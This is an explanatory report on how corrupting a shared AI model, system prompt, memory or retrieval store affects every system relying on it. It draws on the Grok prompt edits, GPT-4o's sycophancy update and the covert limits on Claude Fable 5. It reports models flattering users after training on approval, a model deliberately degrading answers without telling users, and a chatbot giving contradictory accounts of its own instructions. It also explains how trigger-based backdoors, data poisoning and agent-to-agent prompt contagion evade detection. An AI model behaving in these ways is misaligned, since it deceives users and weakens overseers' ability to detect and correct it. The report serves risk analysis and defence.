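# How one corrupted AI model or shared knowledge store exposes every system that relies on it

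## What it means for many AI systems to share one artefact

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. To serve many people at once, a provider runs many copies of the model. Each running copy, called an instance, serves one user or does one task. The instances hold different conversations but use the same weights, and they often share other things, such as a standing instruction or a collection of documents to search. Anything that many instances depend on in this way is a shared artefact. Corrupting it, on purpose or by mistake, can change all of those instances at once.

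Providers share models because it is cheap. Training a leading model is expensive, but each further use costs very little. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the average cost therefore falls as more customers use the same model, and that the market tends towards a few large producers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) studied how to insure AI agents, which plan and act on a task with little supervision. They estimate that over 80% of deployments rely on just three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

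### What the users of one assistant have in common

ChatGPT is a useful example because its parts differ greatly in who shares them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes it as a system that combines a general-purpose model with a content filter. Everyone who uses the same model in ChatGPT uses the same weights, whether they are writing a wedding speech or checking a contract. A change to those weights affects all of them and the customers of any outside company that has built a product on the same model.

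The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instruction an operator places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with one, and the company revises it from time to time. Those revisions do not affect developers who use Claude through its programming interface, and the published text is only one of several versions, used by some chats when web search is off. An altered system prompt therefore has a narrower effect than altered weights, because it changes only one product or some of the chats in it. It can still affect a great many people, as happened when somebody edited the system prompt of the chatbot Grok.

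Agent memory, by contrast, consists of records that an AI agent writes during one task and reads in later ones. The nearest equivalent in ChatGPT belongs to a single person. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes it as details that users have asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference, with an optional second setting that draws on their past chats. Some users can also limit memory to a single project. Corrupting one customer's saved memories would therefore affect one customer. If a company gives a team of agents one memory to read and write, however, corrupting it could affect every agent in the team. Private memories could also slowly influence the weights that users share. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, though by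 default it does not train on content from business and education customers.

The last shared artefact is the retrieval store, a collection of documents that a system searches for material to add to the model's input before the model answers. A person using ChatGPT at home may have none, or only a few uploaded files. If an employer connects an assistant to the company's policies and manuals, every employee who asks a question draws on the same documents. For an assistant that searches the web, the store is the web itself, which has no owner. Trout and colleagues recount that in early 2023 users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then picked up those posts as context in later conversations, and the persona became easier to bring out, though nobody had planned this.

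### From Windows to foundation models

The worry predates the current generation of AI. In September 2003, the computer-security specialist Dan Geer and several co-authors published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper on Microsoft's dominance. They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, most were open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They called this a monoculture, a farming term for a field sown with a single crop. In computing, it means a population whose members share a component and therefore its weaknesses. They saw avoiding a monoculture as the only cure.

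Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @stake after the report came out, but the idea made some progress. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that in March 2006 Microsoft announced a form of diversity for its next system, Windows Vista, which would scramble the arrangement of code to make attacks harder to spread. Customers would all still run Windows, but an attack tuned to one machine's layout would be less likely to work on another. Copies of an AI model have no such variation, because they all use identical weights.

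Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to AI in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They observed that by 2021 almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of these models. An improvement in one could therefore benefit the whole field, but a defect would pass to every system adapted from it. They compared the foundation model to an operating system and called it a potential "single point of failure". Their examples included poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data. Later work also uses the term for planting such material in a retrieval store or a memory.

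Bommasani and colleagues also made the opposite case, which deserves as much weight. A component that serves many applications is a prime target, but its provider can usually draw on far greater resources to defend it than any one of those applications could. If the provider makes the model resistant to an attack, the applications may inherit that resistance. They called this a security "choke point". A thousand small firms that each trained and guarded their own model would not obviously be safer than a thousand firms renting one well-guarded model, though they would fail separately rather than all at once.

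Using separate models does not guarantee separate failures, either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models from different developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Vulnerabilities can also spread through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attempts to measure how much the weaknesses of different models overlap.

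### Changing everyone, or choosing someone

Uniform manipulation is one change to a shared artefact, such as a doctored system prompt, that alters every instance, or every user's experience, in the same way. Targeted manipulation is an attack or message aimed at a chosen person or instance, and the attacker must make a separate effort each time. Examples include a fraudulent email written for one company's accountant and a malicious document slipped to that accountant's AI assistant.

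The total cost of targeted attacks always grows with the number of victims, while the cost of a uniform attack, which corrupts a shared artefact, is mostly fixed. Suppose each targeted attempt costs $10 and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, is 10%. Each victim then costs $100. If corrupting the shared artefact costs $1 million, most of it spent on getting access, the uniform attack also costs $100 per victim at 10,000 users, but only ten cents at ten million. These prices are invented, and AI is narrowing the gap by making convincing personal messages cheaper to write.

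An attacker who spends more to target people individually can tailor each message to the person's job, debts and friendships, while a single sentence in a system prompt has to work on everybody. This advantage is smaller when the shared artefact is a language model, because the model already adapts its answers to whoever is asking. Someone who made a model favour a certain political party would not have to write a separate argument for each user, because the model could personalise the persuasion even though the change was the same for everyone.

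A change that affects every user is easier to notice than a targeted attack, whose victim has nobody to compare notes with and may never learn of it. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, to make it more agreeable. Millions of people had the same odd experience in the same week and could compare notes. Many found the model sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing some users' delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, according to Trout and colleagues.

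The GPT-4o case also shows that the remedy can be simple. One company replaced one artefact and every user had the older behaviour back, whereas the victims of ten thousand targeted attacks would have to be found and helped one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that fixing a model after deployment disrupts the operations that depend on it, and that the measures now available have limited effect. The two accounts are compatible because going back a version is quick when the provider runs the model itself, has a clean earlier copy and knows which copy is clean. Knowing which copy is clean requires provenance, a checkable record of where a file, document or memory entry came from and who changed it. If customers have downloaded the weights, the provider cannot replace them. Restoring a model also does not undo the effects of advice that people have already acted on.

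Vipra and Korinek point out that losing access to a foundation model could be catastrophic for businesses that depend on it, so a provider that withdraws a suspect model may hurt the customers it means to protect. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, ready to take over. This works very well in an outage but helps much less when a model keeps giving fluent, wrong answers, because the developer gets no signal to switch.

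### The same average, a different disaster

If 10,000 instances each have a 1% chance of being compromised over the coming year, the expected number compromised is 100, whether or not they have anything in common. What they share affects how far the actual number is likely to be from 100.

If instances fail independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically strays from the average, is √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of instances and p is the chance that any one of them fails. For 10,000 instances, each with a 1% chance of failing, that is √99, or about 10. If all 10,000 depend on one artefact and fail only through it, either all of them fail or none do, and the standard deviation rises to n√(p(1 − p)), or about 995.

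| | Independent failures | One shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | about 10 | about 995 |
| Chance that no instance fails | about 2 in 10^44 | 99% |
| Chance that every instance fails | 1 in 10^20,000 | 1% |

When failures are independent, an insurer receives some claims every year but almost never a catastrophic number. If it set aside enough for 150 claims, which is five standard deviations above the average, it could almost certainly pay them all. If every customer relied on one shared artefact, the same insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and face 10,000 claims in the other. Real insurers are in roughly this position. Trout and colleagues report that, for now, insurers manage such risks by refusing to cover large outages at the major model providers and by capping policies in the tens of millions of dollars.

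Real systems fall between the two columns because they share some components and differ in others. If ρ is the correlation between any two instances' failures, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Because ρ is multiplied by n − 1, even a small correlation has a large effect in a large population. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect by watching any pair of instances, but it raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100.

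The comparison's weakness is that it keeps the risk fixed at 1%. If Bommasani and colleagues are right about choke points, a well-funded provider might reduce the risk to 0.1%. The expected number of failures a year would then fall from 100 to 10. A shared failure would happen once in a thousand years instead of once in a hundred, but it would still affect all 10,000 instances. Whether the lower risk justifies sharing depends on how much worse simultaneous failures are than the same number spread out. They are much worse for a hospital that can work around a few faulty assistants but not around all of them.

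### A change that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a particular phrase or circumstance, called the trigger. It combines the two kinds of manipulation. The backdoor is in the model's weights, so the attacker has to insert it only once for every copy to have it. But it affects only the people or tasks that match the trigger, which might be anyone who mentions a certain company, or only the attacker, who types a secret phrase.

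Corrupting a shared model may take very little data. Bommasani and colleagues cite two studies from 2021. Schuster and co-workers got a code-completion system to suggest insecure code by adding a few malicious files to its training data, and Carlini and Terzis showed that a targeted attack on a model linking images to text could succeed by changing as few as two of three million training examples. Both studies used models far smaller than today's, and they measured how much poisoned data an attack needs, not how hard it is to get that data into a particular company's training set.

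The trigger removes the main weakness of a uniform change, which is its visibility. Suppose that users notice and report one affected interaction in 100,000. If r is that reporting rate and n now stands for the number of affected interactions, the chance that nobody reports the fault is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). For a fault that appears in a million interactions, that chance is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, but if a trigger confines the same fault to ten interactions, it is 99.99%. The chance falls to 50% at about 69,000 interactions, far more than an attacker interested in one bank or one ministry would need.

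The reporting rate is made up, and the real rate would vary a great deal with the fault. People spot flattery more readily than a slightly worse choice of software library. Reports also tend to come in clusters, because one complaint on social media prompts others to look, and a single report among thousands of ordinary complaints may lead nowhere. But even if users reported one affected interaction in a hundred, a backdoor that fired ten times would go unreported about nine times in ten. User complaints are a good way to detect problems like the one with GPT-4o, but they are close to useless for a backdoor that fires so rarely, so testers would have to find the behaviour without knowing the trigger.

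The trigger also need not be rare. It could be a date or a piece of world news, in which case the backdoor would stay inactive through months of ordinary use, produce no reports, and then act in every copy at once. This would combine the stealth of a targeted attack with the correlated failures of a uniform one.

### Sharing compared with contagion

The worms that worried Geer spread from one computer to another, and a monoculture of Windows machines made this easier. AI agents that exchange messages can pass attacks to each other in the same way, which is easy to confuse with the corruption of a shared artefact.

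*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats correlated failures separately from the spread of errors through networks. Correlated failures include the case where many agents run on a few similar models and so have the same flaws. On the spread of errors, the paper describes contagion experiments. In one, Gu and co-workers simulated up to a million agents that could read both text and images, and planted one malicious image. Its instructions passed from agent to agent during routine exchanges, and the number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. In the simplest model of such growth, each infected agent infects one more every round, so the total doubles each round and passes a million after 20. Lee and Tiwari produced a similar effect with text alone, using a malicious prompt that each compromised agent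 forwarded to others.

Contagion that spreads in twenty rounds is fast, but it leaves defenders some time to act. It needs contact between agents, so defenders can slow it by cutting the links between them or filtering the messages they exchange. Trout and colleagues propose firewalls between organisations' agents, and note that self-spreading attacks have so far appeared only as demonstrations. Cutting links does nothing against corrupted weights, which reach agents that have never exchanged a message. Defenders have to replace the weights instead, but replacement does little against contagion if agents that are still infected can infect the new copies.

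Contagion between agents and reliance on a shared artefact can also make each other worse. Contagion spreads best where every agent has the same weakness, because the message that worked on the first will work on the rest. An infection can also persist in something the agents share. Ju and co-workers, in an experiment that Hammond and colleagues also describe, altered one agent's weights so that it treated false information as knowledge, then let it talk in a group chat. The falsehoods spread through the conversation and persisted where agents saved what they had heard and retrieved it later. If other agents search the store that holds such a false record, it can reach agents that were never in the chat.

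## An edited instruction that changed Grok for every user

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On Musk's social network, X, anyone can tag @grok in a conversation to ask it something, such as whether a post is true. Its public replies there all start from the same system prompt, which somebody edited at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025.

### From the edit to the explanation

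On Monday of that week, the United States had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. On Tuesday, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The original poster said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that when users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses stood for farmers of any race.

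After the edit, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had evidently hard-coded the response, since chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

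Users noticed on Wednesday afternoon, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). That was at least five and three-quarter hours after the edit if the time is Eastern, or at least eight and three-quarters if it is Pacific. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the pattern first. CNBC then reproduced it from several accounts, so it was not confined to one person's conversation.

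xAI gave the time of the edit but not the time of the reversal. Newsday's report dates the fixes to Wednesday, so the edit lasted less than 21 hours. Grok had calmed down a few hours after the outburst began, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, and somebody deleted many of the replies. On Wednesday Grok told CNBC that it appeared to have received an instruction to address the topic, and on Thursday morning it denied this. Neither answer is good evidence, because chatbots can invent accounts of their own instructions.

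Outside researchers had to infer the cause from Grok's behavior. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that xAI was probably adding text about South Africa in front of every user's message. He reasoned that a subtler change to the weights would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but noted that badly done fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could make a model apply a new pattern everywhere.

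xAI confirmed on Thursday night that the prompt was to blame. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carried the news by 9:50 PM Pacific time, about 42 and a half hours after the edit. In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI did not identify the person, give a motive, publish the edited text or explain how the edit got past review.

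An employee had made a similar change three months earlier, in February, adding an instruction that Grok should ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the line in the prompt and xAI removed it. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, and that the system was "working as it should" because the prompts were open to users. But one employee had been able to change the instructions for every user, and apparently one person could still do so in May.

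### What became of xAI's promises

xAI promised three measures after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them.

The prompts went up on GitHub that Thursday. Over the 4 July weekend, readers could see a new instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims, and The Verge reported the change on 7 July. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Publishing the prompts gave outsiders about a day's warning but did not stop the outputs. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission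 and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI blamed a different set of instructions. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, it said, an update to code that runs upstream of the bot had brought back some deprecated text. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's engineers ran experiments on the text to find the lines responsible. They settled on three, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two had it match the tone of a post and reply like a human. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate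 speech.

That explanation fits NPR's report that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok into some of its worst replies. It also means one change could affect users very differently. In May a user could see the fault just by asking about baseball, but in July a user in a friendly thread might have seen nothing wrong.

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published history of the prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so it did not necessarily match what Grok received. This gap was serious because, as Gruber (2025) observed, publishing the prompts had been xAI's main argument for trust after May.

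Outsiders could not inspect the other two measures, but neither prevented the July outputs. A check on prompt edits would not have helped if, as xAI said, the offending lines came from a code update. As for monitoring, staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, but the bot kept answering until about 3 PM. The sixteen-hour response was not clearly better than the one in May.

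xAI was still posting prompt changes in mid-July, including one meant to stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, according to another post by Willison (2025). The promise seems to have lapsed after that. The repository also held prompts for other products, such as the "Explain this post" feature on X, but about a year after its creation SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, showed no update for six months. In April 2026 Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the system prompts of its consumer chat products. Neither source proves that xAI changed its prompts without publishing them, though it would be surprising if Grok had gone half a year without a change.

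While the prompt files were available, New York Times reporters used them to trace how Grok's politics had shifted, The Decoder reported. They ran Grok with its old system prompts and compared its answers to 41 political questions. This method works for changes to the prompt but would not expose a change to the weights. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspected another means of control, such as fine-tuning. An ordinary model update might also explain the change, and the published prompts were not enough to tell which explanation was correct.

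### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's weights and had an effect nobody intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, as a stopgap that was quicker than replacing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

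The fault came from training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

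Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's safety tests focused on what a malicious user might do with the model, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that encouraged an innocent user's bad idea.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, but this was weak evidence. User approval had probably helped cause the problem, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to pass a test that measures whether they are pleased.

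The best warning came from some of the expert testers who talked to the model. They said it "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify flattery as the reason. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good metrics and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to be willing to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's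 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and their complaints were soon widespread.

### The covert limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's safety testing and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that the company would weaken the model's answers about developing frontier language models, such as how to build training infrastructure. Users would not know when this happened. For cybersecurity and biology, however, Anthropic openly passed restricted requests to a less powerful model, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

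Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted Anthropic's list of possible methods: altering the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), or fine-tuning only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

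Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called this "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. Critics also thought the practice broke a basic expectation that a tool either does what a user asks or makes clear that it won't. A researcher could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

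Anthropic said it imposed the limits because recent models can speed up the development of their successors. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, and it did not want to help the people most willing to break them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a separate statement in which the company explained why it kept the limits secret. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it for gaps, whereas an invisible one could be narrower and ship quickly with few false positives.

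This argument has some merit, since people who do not know they have hit a filter cannot learn to get round it. But a researcher caught by mistake would not know to complain. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company kept the restriction itself and warned that users might see more false positives.

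The critics learned of the limits from Anthropic's own document, not from noticing bad answers. The limits would have been harder to notice than the change to Grok, which Golbeck spotted with one photograph from a dog show. Suppose, hypothetically, that a hidden limit cuts a model's success rate on some engineering tasks from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² tasks under each condition, or about 385 with the limit and 385 without it. A large lab might send enough requests, but it would still lack an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Across all traffic, a ten-point drop in 0.03% of requests would lower the average success rate by only 0.003 percentage points.

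How many people a change affects seems to matter more here than whether it is kept secret. Goldman reported that Anthropic had changed Claude Code, its programming tool, earlier in 2026, and that developers complained the tool had got worse. That change was also unannounced, but it affected enough people for them to compare their experiences.

### Sabotage, accident and policy

Users see only the answers, which rarely reveal whether a vendor changed its model on purpose. But the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent another case. If xAI's account is right, the May edit was sabotage, in the sense that somebody knowingly broke the company's rules. Even then, Golbeck was probably right that whoever hard-coded the answer had not meant it to come up so often.

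Requiring a second person's approval is a sensible defence against a rogue employee, but it does much less to stop an owner or executive who can overrule the reviewer. xAI's own statement is the only source for the claim that the edit was unauthorized. Gizmodo suspected that Musk was behind it but acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted to please him.

The GPT-4o failure was an accident. Better tests and more willingness to act on the testers' doubts might have prevented it, but more approvals would not have, because OpenAI's managers had looked at the evidence and approved the launch. It is less clear whether Grok's July outputs were accidental. xAI said the old instructions had returned by accident, but somebody at the company had written them, and xAI had deliberately steered Grok towards political incorrectness only days before they returned.

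The limits on Fable 5 were deliberate policy. Internal review would catch little when the people in charge want the change, and tests would only confirm that it works. Outsiders depend on the vendor to disclose it. Anthropic did disclose the policy, and changed it within a day under public pressure. A company that didn't disclose such a policy might have kept it for much longer.

In May 2025, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* predicted that interventions like the Grok edit would become subtler and more relevant to the conversation. Users noticed the Grok edit because it produced irrelevant answers. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, most users would never have seen its effects, and those who did might have mistaken the answers for Grok's ordinary opinion.

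## How one model's bias can shift the opinions of a whole network

Some platforms put a language model between the writers and readers of posts. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts, and X lets readers ask Grok to explain a post. If the model slightly favours one side of an issue, everyone who uses the feature sends or receives text with the same slant. The text stays on topic, unlike the answers Grok gave after its prompt was edited. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measured such biases and modelled how they might spread through a social network.

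### Rewrites that lean one way

The experiment used nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) and human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. The models, instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning, turned single-sentence arguments into posts and improved existing tweets.

To score the results, Tsirtsis and colleagues built five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checks whether that embedding is closer to the average for texts in favour or the average for texts against. Their combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias of a rewrite is its score minus the original's. Together, the classifiers labelled about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments correctly. That is accurate enough for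 averages over hundreds of posts, but any single score is doubtful.

The models shifted opinions on most topics, and their biases were largely similar across model families. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, made tweets more favourable to feminism, abortion, concern about climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The shift towards both Clinton and Trump may simply come from turning complaints into praise, but that would not explain why Gemma turned 22% of the arguments for the death penalty into posts against it, and fewer than 1% of the arguments against it into posts for it.

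Tsirtsis and colleagues left rewrites that reversed a post's position out of their main analysis because users would be unlikely to post them. In one obvious reversal, a Llama model used the hashtag "ProChoice" in its rewrite of a post whose hashtag called abortion murder. The main results cover only changes in how strongly a post expresses its original position, which a user might well accept.

The models' stated opinions were not a reliable guide to these biases. The correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was only 0.41, and on atheism the stated opinions were favourable but the edits tended to lean against it. Adding one sentence about political views to Gemma's system prompt moved its bias in the expected direction, and conservative sentences weakened or reversed its bias in favour of abortion. Whoever controls the prompt can therefore shift the bias without retraining the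 model.

Users could in principle correct the text before posting it. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked about 1,500 British adults to write political paragraphs and then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. The writers changed the AI text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control because they could reject the AI's suggestions, though two described accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

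Röttger and colleagues found a different distortion: readers judged the AI-assisted writers to be more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. If AI makes both sides more extreme, the average opinion may not change. The two studies are compatible because an edit can both exaggerate a view and favour one side. However, the human readers did not confirm the shift towards one side that the classifiers found.

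### An unseen neighbour for everyone

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 model of opinion to work out how a one-sided bias affects a network. Each person starts with an innate opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, people form a new opinion by taking a weighted average of their innate opinion and the opinions they perceive among their neighbours, the people who influence them. The weight they give to their innate opinion is their stubbornness, λ.

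The AI changes what people perceive. If a neighbour's opinion is x, they see mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is the share of the opinion that the AI keeps and ν is its neutral point, the one opinion it would leave unchanged. A person's new opinion is therefore

λ × (innate opinion) + (1 − λ)m × (neighbours' average) + (1 − λ)(1 − m) × ν.

The last term is the same for two people with the same stubbornness, whoever their neighbours are. It is as if everyone had one extra neighbour whose opinion was always ν. If stubbornness is 0.3 and the AI keeps 90% of each opinion, people give 30% of the weight to their innate view, 63% to their real neighbours and 7% to the AI.

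Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 and the AI's neutral point is 0.8. One rewrite turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a change of 0.03. After the first round, everyone's opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. In the next round, the AI rewrites posts that express 0.521, so people see about 0.549 and move to 0.534. Opinions settle when x = 0.15 + 0.7(0.9x + 0.08), which gives x ≈ 0.557. Everyone's opinion ends up about 0.057 higher than it started, nearly twice the effect of one rewrite, and about 90% of that shift happens in the first five rounds.

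The general multiplier is (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)], or 0.7/0.37 ≈ 1.89 in the example. It applies when everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much total influence as they receive. It is greater than 1 only if m(1 − λ) > λ, which here means a stubbornness below about 0.47. In a more stubborn population, the final shift would be smaller than the effect of a single rewrite.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, replacing the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual rewrites. When 60% of users edited their posts on abortion with Gemma, average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple formula, a multiplier that large requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The simulations may not match the formula, but the highest figure probably describes people who barely hold on to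 their own views.

### One guideline behind Grok's explanations

The same equation covers a tool that explains posts, because the context that the AI adds affects how readers see a neighbour's opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" feature to find out whether a platform's design choices can create a bias. They sent Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using the prompt template that X had published. Grok wrote three claims about each post in each of five runs, for 1,170 claims in all. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

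For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

The researchers removed the template's four guidelines for a good response one at a time and found that only one accounted for the bias, the one to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of giving offence). This guideline added about 20 points to the gap. Without it, neither Grok's extra support for pro-life posts nor its extra opposition to pro-choice posts was statistically significant.

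This guideline does not mention abortion and includes an instruction to remain objective, so a reviewer checking the prompt for political instructions might have approved it. Its effect depends on what Grok treats as the mainstream view, which is hard to predict without running the test. X may not have intended the result. The audit is limited because it covered one topic, used posts from a 2016 dataset and recreated the feature from outside. Still, it shows that an outsider with the template and access to the model can trace a bias to a single line. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that EU law would prevent such a bias, because biased text need not be illegal or false.

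### How much does tailoring add?

Targeted manipulation can fit the argument to each person, but recent experiments suggest that this usually adds little.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received information about the person, such as their initial attitude and their reasons for it, and others were trained on personal data. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no personalisation method added more than one point. A one-sentence instruction to supply facts and evidence, identical for everyone, added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times the average effect of personalisation.

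In a smaller experiment, tailoring alone made an AI assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to judge a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, in some conversations relating its arguments to the person's job or hobbies. The plain version reduced confidence in the experts most. Tailoring alone was about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but tailoring combined with a warm tone did about as well as the plain version. These differences did not detectably affect people's decisions about the budget, and in every group about four in ten participants switched from approving it to rejecting it.

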